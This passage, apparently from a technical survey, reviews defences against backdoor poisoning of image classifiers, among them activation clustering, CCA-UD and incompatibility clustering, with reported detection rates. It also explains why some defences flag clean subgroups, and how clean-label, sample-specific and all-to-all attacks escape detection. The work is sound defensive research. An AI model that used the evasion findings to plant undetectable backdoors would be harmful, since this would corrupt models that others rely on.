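On MNIST, Guo and colleagues' brightness trigger is a ramp that rises by about 1.4 grey levels per column from left to right, on a scale of 0 to 255. Blurring replaces each pixel with the average of a small square around it, which on an even slope equals the pixel's original value, so the ramp stays almost unchanged except at the edges of the image.

Cluster Impurity's average AUC against the ramp was 0.178, far below chance, because blurring changed the predictions for clean images more often than for poisoned ones. The trigger probably survived the blurring and kept the poisoned images in the target class, while some of the clean images became harder to recognise.

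Blurring can weaken a trigger even when it covers the whole image. Guo and colleagues added a wave that repeats six times across 28 pixels to images of traffic signs, then blurred them with a 5 × 5 filter. The filter is slightly wider than one full wave, so the light and dark parts nearly cancel. By a simple calculation, about 7% of the wave's strength remains. The average AUC was 0.958. However, the filter has to suit the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

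The test fails on clean-label attacks even when blurring removes the trigger. Removing the trigger from a correctly labelled 7 leaves an ordinary 7, so the prediction stays the same. The average AUC for these attacks on MNIST was 0.488, about the same as guessing. For clean-label attacks with a ramp on clothing images, it was 0.106.

Unlike the size rule, Cluster Impurity doesn't require poison to be a minority of the class. With the 3 × 3 pattern and wrong labels, the AUC was still 0.953 at a poisoning ratio of 55%. But the threshold was again hard to set, and Guo and colleagues found none that worked in all cases. When they fixed one in advance, the detection rate ranged from 32% to 83% across poisoning ratios, although the AUC was never below 0.876.

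### CCA-UD: adding the cluster's features to other samples

Guo and colleagues' own defence, CCA-UD, clusters the data and analyses the cluster centres. It adds a cluster's unusual features to clean samples of other classes and checks whether the network then assigns those samples to the suspect class. If the cluster contains the trigger's features, adding them should activate the backdoor.

The defender first compresses each class's activations to two dimensions with UMAP, then clusters them by density with DBSCAN. Guo and colleagues count a sample as part of a dense region if at least 20 samples, including itself, lie within a distance of 0.8 of it. DBSCAN joins overlapping dense regions into clusters, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance. The clusters also don't tend toward equal sizes, so DBSCAN can isolate a small group. The defender treats any sample that belongs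 to no cluster as poisoned without further testing, though there are usually very few of these.

For the rest of the test, the defender goes back to the full activations. Let f(x) be the activations of a sample x, and g the final step that turns activations into a class. For a cluster C in class i, the defender computes

β = (average of f(x) over C) − (average of f(x) over trusted samples of class i).

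The defender then adds β to the activations of every trusted sample from the other classes. The flip rate is

R = (1/N) Σ 1[g(max(0, f(x) + β)) = i],

where N is the number of those samples, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The maximum replaces negative values with zero, because the activations in this layer can't be negative. A cluster counts as poisoned if R ≥ 1 − θ, where θ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

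Suppose a network for traffic signs has only four activations, and the suspect class is "speed limit".

| | Stop features | Speed features | Warning features | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted speed limits, average | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspect cluster, average | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| β | 5 | −5 | 0 | 6 |
| Clean warning sign | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Warning sign plus β, negatives set to 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

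Let the scores for "stop" and "warning" equal their own features, and let the score for "speed limit" equal the speed features plus twice the sticker feature. After the addition, the warning sign scores 5 for stop, 5 for warning and 12 for speed limit, so its label flips to speed limit. A clean stop sign also flips, because it scores 12 for speed limit and 10 for stop.

A clean cluster of slightly unusual speed-limit signs might have an average of (0, 4, 1, 0). Then β is (0, −1, 1, 0), and neither the warning sign nor the stop sign flips.

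Subtracting the trusted average matters because the features of ordinary speed-limit signs could otherwise push other samples into that class. After the subtraction, β contains mainly the trigger and, if the labels are wrong, the difference between the source and target classes. The test therefore also applies to clean-label attacks, where only the trigger remains.

### How CCA-UD compares with Cluster Impurity

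The table gives Guo and colleagues' average AUC on MNIST over a range of poisoning ratios.

| Method | 3 × 3 pattern, wrong labels | Ramp, wrong labels | 3 × 3 pattern, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.785 |
| Cluster Impurity | 0.964 | 0.178 | 0.488 |
| CCA-UD | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.981 |

Of the five methods tested, CCA-UD performed best on both attacks with wrong labels. On the clean-label attacks, SCAn (0.984) and Beatrix (0.990) did slightly better than CCA-UD. Beatrix compares the correlations between a sample's features with those in trusted data.

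The fixed threshold also worked. With the 3 × 3 pattern and wrong labels, CCA-UD detected 91% of the poisoned samples at a poisoning ratio of 2.5% and 99% at 5%. At 55%, where activation clustering and SCAn both failed, it detected all the poisoned samples and flagged 5% of the clean samples in the class. Its lowest detection rate on MNIST was 87%, for the ramp at a ratio of 3.5%.

On CIFAR-10, it caught an average of 99.6% of the poison across three kinds of attack, including one that slightly warps each image, with a false alarm rate of 0.2% in the target class. In the face recognition experiment with three triggers, it caught 99.7%, while SCAn caught two thirds.

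These results require trusted data. Guo and colleagues used 100 clean samples per class, which the method needs to compute each class's average, run the flip test, and set the threshold. Cluster Impurity can run without clean samples.

A few mistakes in the trusted data may be tolerable, at least for the averages. If a fraction q of the trusted speed-limit signs were poisoned, their average would move a fraction q of the way towards the poison, and β would shrink by the same fraction. With 5% contamination, β would keep 95% of its length. But if the defender took the "trusted" samples from a source that the attacker largely controls, β would nearly vanish for the poisoned cluster.

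### Incompatibility clustering: groups that do not help each other

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) uses retraining both to form the clusters and to choose between them. Training on clean stop signs should help a network recognise other clean stop signs, but training on stop signs labelled "speed limit" should not, and may make it worse at this.

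To make this precise, let ε(S) be the average error on a set S after training on a random fraction α of S, typically a quarter or a half. Let ε(S|T) be the error on S when the training samples come from S and another set T together. T is incompatible with S if

ε(S) ≤ ε(S|T),

so that adding T does not reduce the error on S. Jin and colleagues prove that if clean and poisoned data are incompatible in both directions, and so are all their subsets, then the smallest subset with the lowest possible error is either all clean or all poisoned. Mixing in data from the other group can't lower the error.

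Checking every possible subset would be impossible, so their algorithm approximates the search:

1. Train on a random sample of the current set.
2. Measure how well the model fits every sample in the dataset, and keep the ones it fits best.
3. Repeat with a smaller set each time, until the set reaches its target size.
4. Put this set aside and start again on the remaining data.

The algorithm produces subsets that should each be entirely clean or entirely poisoned. It doesn't use activations or need trusted data.

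Jin and colleagues train one model on each subset and use the models' votes to decide which subsets to keep. A model votes for a subset if it classifies more than half of that subset correctly, and its vote is weighted by the number of samples it was trained on. They keep a subset if it receives more than half of the total weighted vote.

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 samples produces clean subsets of 4,000, 3,500 and 1,800, and a poisoned one of 700. If the three clean models vote for one another, each clean subset receives at least 9,300 votes, while the poisoned subset gets only its own 700. But if the images in the subset of 1,800 are so unusual that only its own model classifies them correctly, it gets only 1,800 votes and the defender loses those clean images.

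The vote therefore relies on most of the dataset as a whole being clean. It can still be correct when poisoned samples outnumber clean ones in one class.

Jin and colleagues tested the defence in 165 scenarios on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They counted it as successful if the trigger then changed fewer than 1% of test predictions from the correct class to the target class.

| Share of source class poisoned | Successful defences |
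|---|---|
| 5% | 50 of 55 |
| 10% | 48 of 55 |
| 20% | 36 of 55 |

Overall, the defence succeeded in 134 of 165 cases. On CIFAR-10 with a small patch and one source class, it succeeded in 22 of 24 cases, while the best of three earlier methods, including activation clustering, succeeded in 5. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from about 93% to 91%, and accuracy on traffic signs stayed at about 94%.

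The defence weakened as the amount of poison grew, whereas k-means has more trouble with small amounts. A model trained on a random sample with more poison is more likely to learn the backdoor, and it then fits clean and poisoned images equally well. The defence also had trouble with larger triggers on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a small picture, such as a copyright sign, the defence succeeded in 12 of 24 cases, and in only one of eight with 20% poison.

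It succeeded in 41 of 45 clean-label cases, where exclusionary reclassification would probably fail. These attacks strongly distorted the images towards other classes before adding the trigger. Training on the distorted images made the network worse at recognising the other classes, so these images were incompatible with the clean data. An attack that only adds a small pattern to ordinary images might not have this effect, because those images would still help the network learn their class.

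### Using training loss or another model

Other defences also rank samples by how well a network fits them, but they differ in which end of the ranking they treat as poisoned. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates samples whose loss falls unusually fast early in training. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label, and it can fall quickly on poisoned samples because a simple trigger can be easier to learn than the real object. Iterative trimmed loss minimisation, which Jin and colleagues used for comparison, instead removes samples with a high loss.

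Each could be right for some attacks or at some stage of training. A mislabelled stop sign is hard to fit before the network has learned the trigger, and easy afterwards. Jin and colleagues' vote makes it unnecessary to choose, because a well-fitted subset can still turn out to be poisoned.

A defender can also replace the retrained network with one from elsewhere. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP as a "weak but clean classifier". CLIP is a general model of images and text that can sort pictures into named classes without further training. It wasn't trained on the suspect dataset, so poison left behind by a bad split can't influence it, and the defender doesn't have to train a new model for each cluster.

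CLIP may itself have a backdoor, but the defence still worked with a backdoored CLIP and did not pass that backdoor on. CLIP's usefulness probably depends on the subject, since a general model is likely to be better at telling cats from lorries than at reading chest X-rays. Simply comparing CLIP's answers with the labels would also miss clean-label poison.

### Measuring what drives the classification

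*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), a paper on detecting intrusions into computer networks, clusters samples by how much each input feature contributes to the classification. The method assumes that the trigger's features contribute much the same amount in every poisoned sample, while the contributions of other features vary. The defender compares the average contributions between clusters to see which features differ. Unlike a size or silhouette score, this comparison can point to the trigger itself, but a person must then investigate whether the cause is malicious.

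Other tests search for the target class without using the training set. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes one that looks for the smallest change that makes the network classify most clean images of one class as another. It repeats this search for every ordered pair of classes, or 90 times for ten classes. If one pair needs an unusually small change, the network probably has a backdoor between those two classes. This doesn't identify the poisoned samples, but a defender who has the training set would know which class to examine.

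A class can also be easy to move samples into because of its own strong features. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), such classes can cause false alarms even in networks without a backdoor. Its method suppresses each class's normal features during the search, so that they can't account for a high score. CCA-UD subtracts the trusted class average for a similar purpose.

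## Clean classes that split on their own

All the tests so far look for a group of samples that stands apart from its class. The group may be small, tightly packed or close to another class, or a network trained without it may label it differently. Both poisoned and clean data can produce each of these signs.

Some false alarms arise because k-means has cut a single group in half, and better statistics can reduce these. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, generating artificial data with only one cluster and running the whole procedure on it to see how large a difference appears by chance.

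This doesn't help if a clean class really contains two groups, such as speed-limit signs photographed by day and by night. Even a perfect test would report two groups, and a defender who took that as evidence of poison would be wrong.

### Where clean clusters come from

Label errors can also split a clean class, as subgroups like the night-time signs do. If an annotator mistakenly labels fifty stop signs as speed limits, those images will probably lie near the other stop signs, so the median rule may mark them. A network retrained without them will probably classify them as stop signs too. The defender would be right to correct the labels, even though there was no attack.

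Near-duplicate images form very tight clusters because their activations are nearly identical. The LISA traffic sign images, for example, come from video, so neighbouring frames can show the same sign. Images from one camera or hospital may also share a tint, a border or a date stamp. If most of them belong to one class, the network can learn to associate that detail with the class, much as it would learn a trigger.

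Tamang suggests that near-duplicates or visual subclasses may have caused the false alarms in two of the five clean CIFAR-10 runs, but does not confirm this.

### Merged digits and mixed warning signs

The most reassuring evidence comes from Chen and colleagues. They deliberately tested varied classes to see whether k-means would separate the poison or follow the natural variation in the class, and whether poison from several sources would stay together.

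They used the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s for this, along with the LISA warning signs, which include signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips and traffic lights.

| Source of the poison | Target class | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | merged 7, 8 and 9 | 99.93% | 99.78% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | merged 7, 8 and 9 | 99.9% | 99.68% |
| merged 7, 8 and 9 | 0 | 99.98% | 99.95% |
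| 7, 8 and 9 | 0 | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| stop signs and speed limits | warning signs | 100% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues attribute this to training, which required the network to tell the three digits from 4s, 5s and 6s but not from one another.

However, every class in the table contained poison. The results show that k-means separates out the poison when there is enough of it, but not what a defender would conclude about a clean class. On the clean merged class, k-means gave a 30/70 split, and a 35% size cut-off wrongly flags the smaller cluster as poison.

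Whether k-means isolates the poison also depends on how much there is. The earlier formula gives the reduction in squared error from separating a group with share s at distance m from the rest as s(1 − s)m². For one of three equally common digits, this is about 0.22m². Isolating 15% poison at a distance d reduces the error by about 0.13d², so k-means splits off the poison instead if d is more than about 1.3 times m. With 2% poison, d would have to be more than about 3.4 times m. A varied class could therefore hide a small amount of poison as well as cause false alarms.

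Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, without false alarm rates for clean ones. Chen and colleagues did publish cluster sizes and silhouette scores for clean classes, but only for ten.

### The same procedure, used to find subgroups

Researchers who study fairness and reliability also cluster activations. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) does so to find rare groups that a network handles badly. Its method, GEORGE, starts with almost the same steps as activation clustering, but compresses the activations with UMAP and uses silhouette scores to choose the number of clusters.

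GEORGE then retrains the network to do better on whichever cluster has the highest error, whereas a backdoor defence would delete a suspicious cluster.

The table shows how well its clusters matched known subgroups. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that the cluster contains. The last column gives the cluster's estimated size, which is the subgroup's share times recall divided by precision.

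| Class | Subgroup | Share of class | Precision | Recall | Estimated cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9 | 8s | 1.2% | 54% | 74% | 1.6% |
| Water birds | on land | 5% | 19% | 91% | 24% |
| Land birds | on water | 5% | 33% | 93% | 14% |
| Benign skin lesions | needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% | 27% |
| Blond people | men | 6% | 14% | 88% | 38% |
| Blond people, activations from a general image model | men | 6% | 93% | 68% | 4% |

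By this estimate, all but one of these clean clusters would fall below a 35% size cut-off.

The 8s are a direct test of Chen and colleagues' explanation, because they also come from MNIST. Sohoni and colleagues had removed 95% of the 8s to make them rare. The network only had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, so it never had to tell an 8 from a 7. Yet in 80% of runs one cluster contained at least 74% of the 8s, although only about half of that cluster was 8s. A distinction the network doesn't have to learn seems to be weaker in its activations but still present.

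GEORGE also found groups that nobody had labelled. In 60% of runs on the digits, it divided the 7s into two groups with different styles. Differences in style might also explain why Chen and colleagues' clean 4s split 30/70.

Plain k-means would miss many of these groups. When Sohoni and colleagues first tried k-means and Gaussian mixtures, both often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. Activation clustering uses k-means, so it avoids some false alarms but also misses small amounts of poison. A defence that uses density-based clustering to catch smaller amounts of poison, as CCA-UD does, is likely to find more clean subgroups too, so its next test has to identify them as clean.

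Training several networks and keeping only the alarms that recur would help filter out accidental splits. But the 8s, the two styles of 7 and the biopsy group appeared in 60% to 80% of runs, so a majority vote would keep them.

### A patch that nobody planted

In the ISIC collection of skin-lesion images, 48% of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch that is not part of the lesion. The patch closely resembles a trigger and makes those images easy to classify. After combining two clusters of images without patches, Sohoni and colleagues could identify such images with more than 99% precision and 97% recall.

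If the network has learned that a patch means "benign", a patch beside a malignant lesion could cause a wrong diagnosis, as a trigger would. The network's AUC for telling malignant from benign lesions was 0.957 overall, but 0.922 on images without a patch and 0.875 when the benign images showed only lesions that had needed a biopsy.

A defender who found the patches would have good reason to remove them or collect more varied images, but deleting the biopsy cluster would lose the benign lesions that doctors had found hardest to diagnose.

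### Why weak groups raise the alarm

Sohoni and colleagues argue that the subgroups a network classifies least accurately are the easiest to separate. If a network makes more errors on one subgroup than on the rest of the class, that subgroup's activations must lie closer to the boundary with another class, or across it. The larger the difference in accuracy, the more separable the groups must be. The median rule also uses closeness to another class as its sign of poisoning.

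Their results for blond men suggest that exclusionary reclassification has the same problem. The task was to classify photographs of faces as "blond" or "not blond". An ordinarily trained network was right 95.7% of the time overall but only 40.3% of the time for blond men. It therefore classified the other 59.7% as "not blond". If those men formed a suspect cluster, the score would be

40.3 / 59.7 ≈ 0.68,

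which is below the default threshold of 1. The rule would mark the cluster as poisoned and name "not blond" as the source class, although every label was correct. This network had even trained on other blond men. Without them, its score would probably be lower still.

Deleting the cluster would leave the network with fewer examples of a group it already gets wrong. GEORGE instead raised accuracy on blond men to 53.7%, or 87.3% when it clustered the activations of the general image model. The harm from deleting their images would barely show in overall accuracy, since blond men make up only 6% of the blond class. Bi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a defence's performance separately for each subgroup.

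### Clean sets with high silhouette scores

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 "natural backdoors" in 56 downloaded models that had been trained on clean data. A natural backdoor is a change to the input that reliably causes a particular wrong classification. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image network assign 94% of the test images to a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review classifier's result for 90% of the test reviews.

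They found patches by starting with a candidate and adjusting it to increase the network's score for the chosen class while keeping the patch small. Most triggers fitted to three networks also worked on other networks trained on the same dataset, which suggests that the weaknesses come largely from the data.

They then tested whether activation clustering could detect images with these triggers. For each label, they collected the last-hidden-layer activations of images from ImageNet's validation set, a standard set of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. They used k-means to split each label's activations into two clusters and calculated the silhouette score of the split. They did this once with only clean images and once with triggered images added.

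The scores of the clean sets overlapped with those of the sets with added images, and many clean sets scored above the contaminated ones. The contaminated sets should have scored higher if the score revealed the triggers. This was true of both patches and changes of style, and of triggers that worked on every class or only on one.

The training data contained none of the triggers, so nothing in training would have led the networks to develop neurons that responded only to the triggers. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the silhouette score detects planted backdoors.

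It is better evidence about false alarms, because the high-scoring clean sets contained only clean images and came from normally trained networks. A cut-off low enough to catch most of the contaminated sets would also have flagged many clean ones. But the validation set has only 50 images per class, so its scores probably vary more by chance than those of a full training class. Tao and colleagues plot the scores but give no false alarm rate.

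Natural weaknesses also cause errors in tests that search a finished model for a trigger. According to Tao and colleagues, *EX-RAY* (2021) found that these weaknesses caused such tests to flag many clean models.

### Two histories, one dataset

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that better clustering alone can't solve this problem. They claim that without information about the structure of the clean data, a detector cannot in general distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

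To demonstrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other things with hats as cats. Natural features can have the same effect. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet network predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer".

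Suppose an attacker adds convincing hats to a hundred pictures of cats in a training set. A photographer who likes dressing up cats could have contributed exactly the same pictures. The two training sets would be identical, so any test that uses only the training set must give the same result for both. It must therefore either flag the photographer's harmless pictures or miss the attack.

Training a network on the data doesn't help, because both histories lead to the same network, apart from random variation in training. Every rule for choosing a cluster therefore relies on an assumption about what clean data looks like:

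| Rule | What it assumes about clean data |
|---|---|
| Relative size | No class contains a separate group smaller than the cut-off |
| Median distance | No subgroup lies closer to another class than to its own |
| Silhouette score | No class forms two clearly separated groups |
| SCAn | Samples vary in the same way in every class |
| Exclusionary reclassification | A network can classify each subgroup correctly by learning from the rest of its class |

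Trusted data can support or correct these assumptions. If a trusted set contains cats in hats, the defender knows that such pictures can be clean. But a small trusted set may contain no examples of a rare subgroup.

A network that classifies anything with a hat as a cat has a weakness that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone poisoned the training pictures. This is a good reason to fix the network, but not to accuse whoever supplied the pictures of poisoning them, and deleting the pictures may not be the best repair.

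Pichler and colleagues prove a related result for the simpler question of whether a dataset contains any poison. They consider a detector that is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean samples. The poisoned samples may come from a small part of that distribution, so each one looks ordinary. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, then any detector will do no better than guessing for some combination of clean data and attack.

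With a finite number M of possible inputs, the training set must contain at least roughly

√(β M ln(1/2α))

samples, where β is the permitted overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions and α is the permitted error rate. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels have M = 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values. With β = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the required number of samples has more than 900 digits.

This worst-case result applies to detectors that must work against every attack on every kind of data, so it doesn't rule out a detector that works well against stickers on traffic signs. If β is zero, meaning no poisoned sample could also be a clean one, the bound disappears.

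### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength by how much the network learns from one more example. Let g(k) be the network's average performance on samples with a feature when its training set contains k other samples with that feature. The strength at k is

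s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose 100 samples contain the trigger. The network should fail to give triggered images the attacker's label if none of these samples are in the training set, so g(0) is low. If the backdoor works, g(100) is high, so g must rise somewhere in between. The assumption is that, at a chosen point in this range, the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of samples.

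Khaddaj and colleagues tie the assumption to the success of the attack. If another feature were stronger than the planted one, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. But this argument shows only that performance rises somewhere, not that it rises steeply where the defender measures it.

That difference mattered in one of their eight experiments on CIFAR-10. They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data to estimate how each sample affected the others. With 5% of the dataset poisoned, a random half usually contained enough poison for the network to learn the backdoor, so adding more had almost no effect. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean samples with an AUC of only 0.609. When they trained on random subsets containing 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.993.

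If the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin, and the estimates are accurate, the group with the greatest estimated strength provably consists of exactly the poisoned samples. Finding that group requires knowing its size, and an exact search takes too much computation. The practical version tries several sizes, uses an approximate search and removes the highest-scoring 10% of the dataset, or 20% in the experiment with the weak signal.

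With this defence, accuracy on triggered images after retraining was between 83% and 85% in all eight experiments, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Activation clustering improved accuracy on triggered images by less than ten percentage points in every case. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one to three points.

The method doesn't solve the problem of false alarms, because every dataset has a strongest feature. On a clean dataset, the practical version would still remove 10% of the samples. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, since a few pictures of it quickly improve the network's accuracy on that breed. A defender would want to keep subgroups like this.

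### One poisoned class in a thousand

False alarms matter more as the number of classes grows. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes, one of them poisoned, and a rule has a 95% chance of flagging the poisoned class and a 5% chance of flagging each clean one. The rule will flag about 50 clean classes on average (999 × 0.05), and at most one poisoned class.

| Number of classes | Expected false accusations | Share of accusations that are correct |
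|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 68% |
| 100 | 4.95 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 49.95 | 1.9% |

The rule is equally accurate in all three rows. On a benchmark with ten classes, a flagged class is more likely poisoned than not, but with 1,000 classes, about 98% of flagged classes are clean.

The table also assumes that there has been an attack. If one dataset in 100 contains a poisoned class, only about one accusation in 5,300 is correct.

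In a poisoned dataset of 1,000 classes, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flagged classes to be poisoned. A test on ten clean classes can't show that the rate is this low, because even a rule with a 5% false alarm rate has a 60% chance of flagging none of them.

A rate of 5% may also be too low. *RPP* (2026) reports that activation clustering wrongly flagged between 2.8% and 26.7% of clean samples across ten attacks. A false alarm usually flags 30% to 50% of a class, so if most of these errors came from clean classes, even 2.8% of samples would mean false alarms in more than 5% of classes.

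A second test would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, about 2.5 clean classes and 0.9 poisoned ones would fail both tests. But a real subgroup can make a clean class fail several tests for the same reason. A cluster of blond men could be small, close to the "not blond" class and misclassified after retraining. A defender who counted these as three independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

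## Poisoned samples that do not separate

A defence can also miss a working backdoor because the poisoned samples never form a suspicious cluster. The rules above all assume that poisoned and clean samples occupy different regions of the activation space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) calls this the latent separability assumption and notes that a family of defences relies on it.

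If the two groups overlap, no choice of rule helps. For any rule that judges samples by their activations,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned activations. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. At TV = 0, a rule that flags 30% of the poison will on average flag 30% of the clean samples in the class too.

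### Overlap and poor clustering

Poison can also go unnoticed when it is distinct from the clean data, because k-means may fail to isolate it. The defender then sees a class with no suspicious cluster, just as when the poison is not distinct.

Suppose the clean and poisoned samples follow two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, and their means are 4σ apart. A cut halfway between the means catches 97.7% of the poison and flags 2.3% of the clean samples. But if only 3% of the class is poison, k-means isolates it only if the means are about 4.7σ apart, so at 4σ it will probably split the clean data instead. A better clustering method could separate the two. If the means are only 0.5σ apart, the halfway cut catches 60% of the poison and flags 40% of the clean samples, and no clustering method can do much better.

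Researchers who know which samples are poisoned can tell these failures apart by running a second detector on the same activations. If it finds the poison, the activations did separate. They can also inspect the clusters, which Tamang did not do for the failed test on CIFAR-10.

### Clean-label attacks

Clean-label poisoned samples have all the normal features of their class, and only the trigger distinguishes them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes such samples as lying on or near the region of legitimate data, where simple label checks and spectral filters fail.

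The measurements are less discouraging. The table gives the average AUC that Guo and colleagues found on MNIST for clean-label attacks with the 3 × 3 pattern.

| Poisoning ratio | Successful attacks (of 10) | Activation clustering | SCAn | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 3 | 0.533 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| 9.6% | 3 | 0.528 | 0.980 | 0.972 |
| 13.4% | 3 | 0.610 | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| 18.6% | 5 | 0.746 | 0.985 | 0.991 |

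At a poisoning ratio of 9.6%, activation clustering was barely better than guessing, but the other two methods separated the same samples almost perfectly. The poisoned samples were therefore distinct, and k-means failed to isolate them. On clothing images with the same poisoning ratio, activation clustering had an AUC of 0.513, while CCA-UD detected all the poisoned samples. These averages cover only three successful attacks each, and poisoned samples from attacks that failed to plant a backdoor might have overlapped more with clean ones.

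Beatrix, a newer detector, didn't help on the clothing images, where it had an AUC of 0.456 and caught 2.5% of the poisoned samples. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the 9,216 features in that layer, because Beatrix relies on products of features, which become less informative in so many dimensions.

Yuan and colleagues tested two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 5% of the dataset poisoned. All the poison was in one class, so it made up half of that class. Against SIG, which adds the same wave pattern to every image it poisons, activation clustering flagged no images, poisoned or clean, while SCAn caught 99.5% of the poison. The size rule probably failed, as it does whenever a class splits evenly.

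The other attack, CTRL, uses triggers that vary between images. Activation clustering and SCAn detected none of its poisoned samples. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overlap, and the target class looks fairly compact in their plot of the last convolutional layer.

SCAn's detection rate of zero does not prove that the poisoned and clean images overlapped, because SCAn may have separated the target class well and then flagged the clean half. It wrongly flagged 5% of the clean images, or about 2,375, and the target class contained about 2,500 clean images. The flagged images could also have come from another class.

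On the VGG19 network, the gradient method caught 91% of the CTRL poison, while SCAn caught 6%. VGG19 passes each layer's output only to the next layer, so samples with the same label and the same activations at a given layer have the same gradient there. The poisoned activations must therefore have differed from the clean ones in the layer the gradient method used, even if SCAn could not detect a difference in the layer it used.

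Methods that don't use activations can also catch this poison. Cognitive Distillation, which fits a mask to each image and measures the mask's size, found 99.4% of the poisoned images with a PreAct-ResNet18 network and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the clean ones.

### Triggers that differ between images

If every poisoned image carries the same sticker, the sticker should shift all their activations in a similar direction. A sample-specific trigger can shift each image differently. Suppose the trigger always moves the activations by a distance t, but in one of m perpendicular directions, each equally common. The average of the poisoned samples then moves by only

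t / √m.

With 25 directions, the centre of the poisoned samples moves a fifth as far as it would with one. Rules that compare cluster centres would have a much smaller shift to detect, and k-means would have trouble grouping the poisoned samples into one cluster.

But a network may respond similarly to two triggers that look different to a person. Guo and colleagues suggest that when an attacker applies the same kind of processing to every image, such as a slight warp, the network learns to recognise the traces of that processing as a common fingerprint. In their tests on CIFAR-10, CCA-UD had an AUC close to 1 against the warping attack at every poisoning ratio.

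Detection rates also vary more than you would expect from the mechanism alone. Yuan and colleagues measured the following rates for SCAn with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

| Sample-specific attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| SSBA (an invisible pattern for each image) | 97.3% | 89.8% |
| Input-Aware (a trigger generated from each image) | 99.2% | 65.0% |
| WaNet (a slight warp) | 87.4% | 0% |

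On a dataset of textures, SCAn found none of the Input-Aware poison even with PreAct-ResNet18.

Sample-specific triggers can be easier to detect than fixed ones. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2024), tested activation clustering on images of German traffic signs. It caught 99.1% of the poison from SSBA, a sample-specific attack, but only 0.3% of the poison with an ordinary patch and none of the poison with a faint overlaid picture. It also flagged 17.5% of the clean samples in the SSBA test. We therefore can't predict whether poison will separate just from knowing that its trigger varies.

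### Attacks on many classes

In an all-to-all attack, every class contains poisoned samples. The same trigger leads to "cat" on one image and "deer" on another, so the network still has to recognise the object. The poisoned activations may therefore keep more of the object's normal features than in an attack with one target.

When poison is spread across every class, methods that compare classes have a further problem because they have no clean class to compare with. This doesn't directly affect activation clustering, which judges each class separately. It can even help the method, because each class receives less poison.

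Yuan and colleagues ran the same attacks on CIFAR-10 with one, five and ten target classes, always poisoning 10% of the dataset. The second column follows from the class sizes, and the others give detection rates with PreAct-ResNet18.

| Target classes | Poison in each | Activation clustering, patch | Activation clustering, SSBA | SCAn, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50% | 0% | 0% | 96–97% |
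| 5 | 17% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 28.8% | 50.0% | 0% |

For activation clustering, the pattern matches the MNIST results, where the size rule worked best between about 15% and 30% poison. With ten targets, the results also depended on the network. On VGG19, activation clustering caught 79.5% of the patch poison and 99.4% of the SSBA poison.

SCAn went from almost complete success with one target class to complete failure with five, although half the classes were still clean. With PreAct-ResNet18, the gradient method detected at least 97% of the poisoned samples in every test with these two triggers and five or ten target classes. When each of the five target classes had its own trigger, the detection rate fell to 58.1% for activation clustering and 92.0% for the gradient method.

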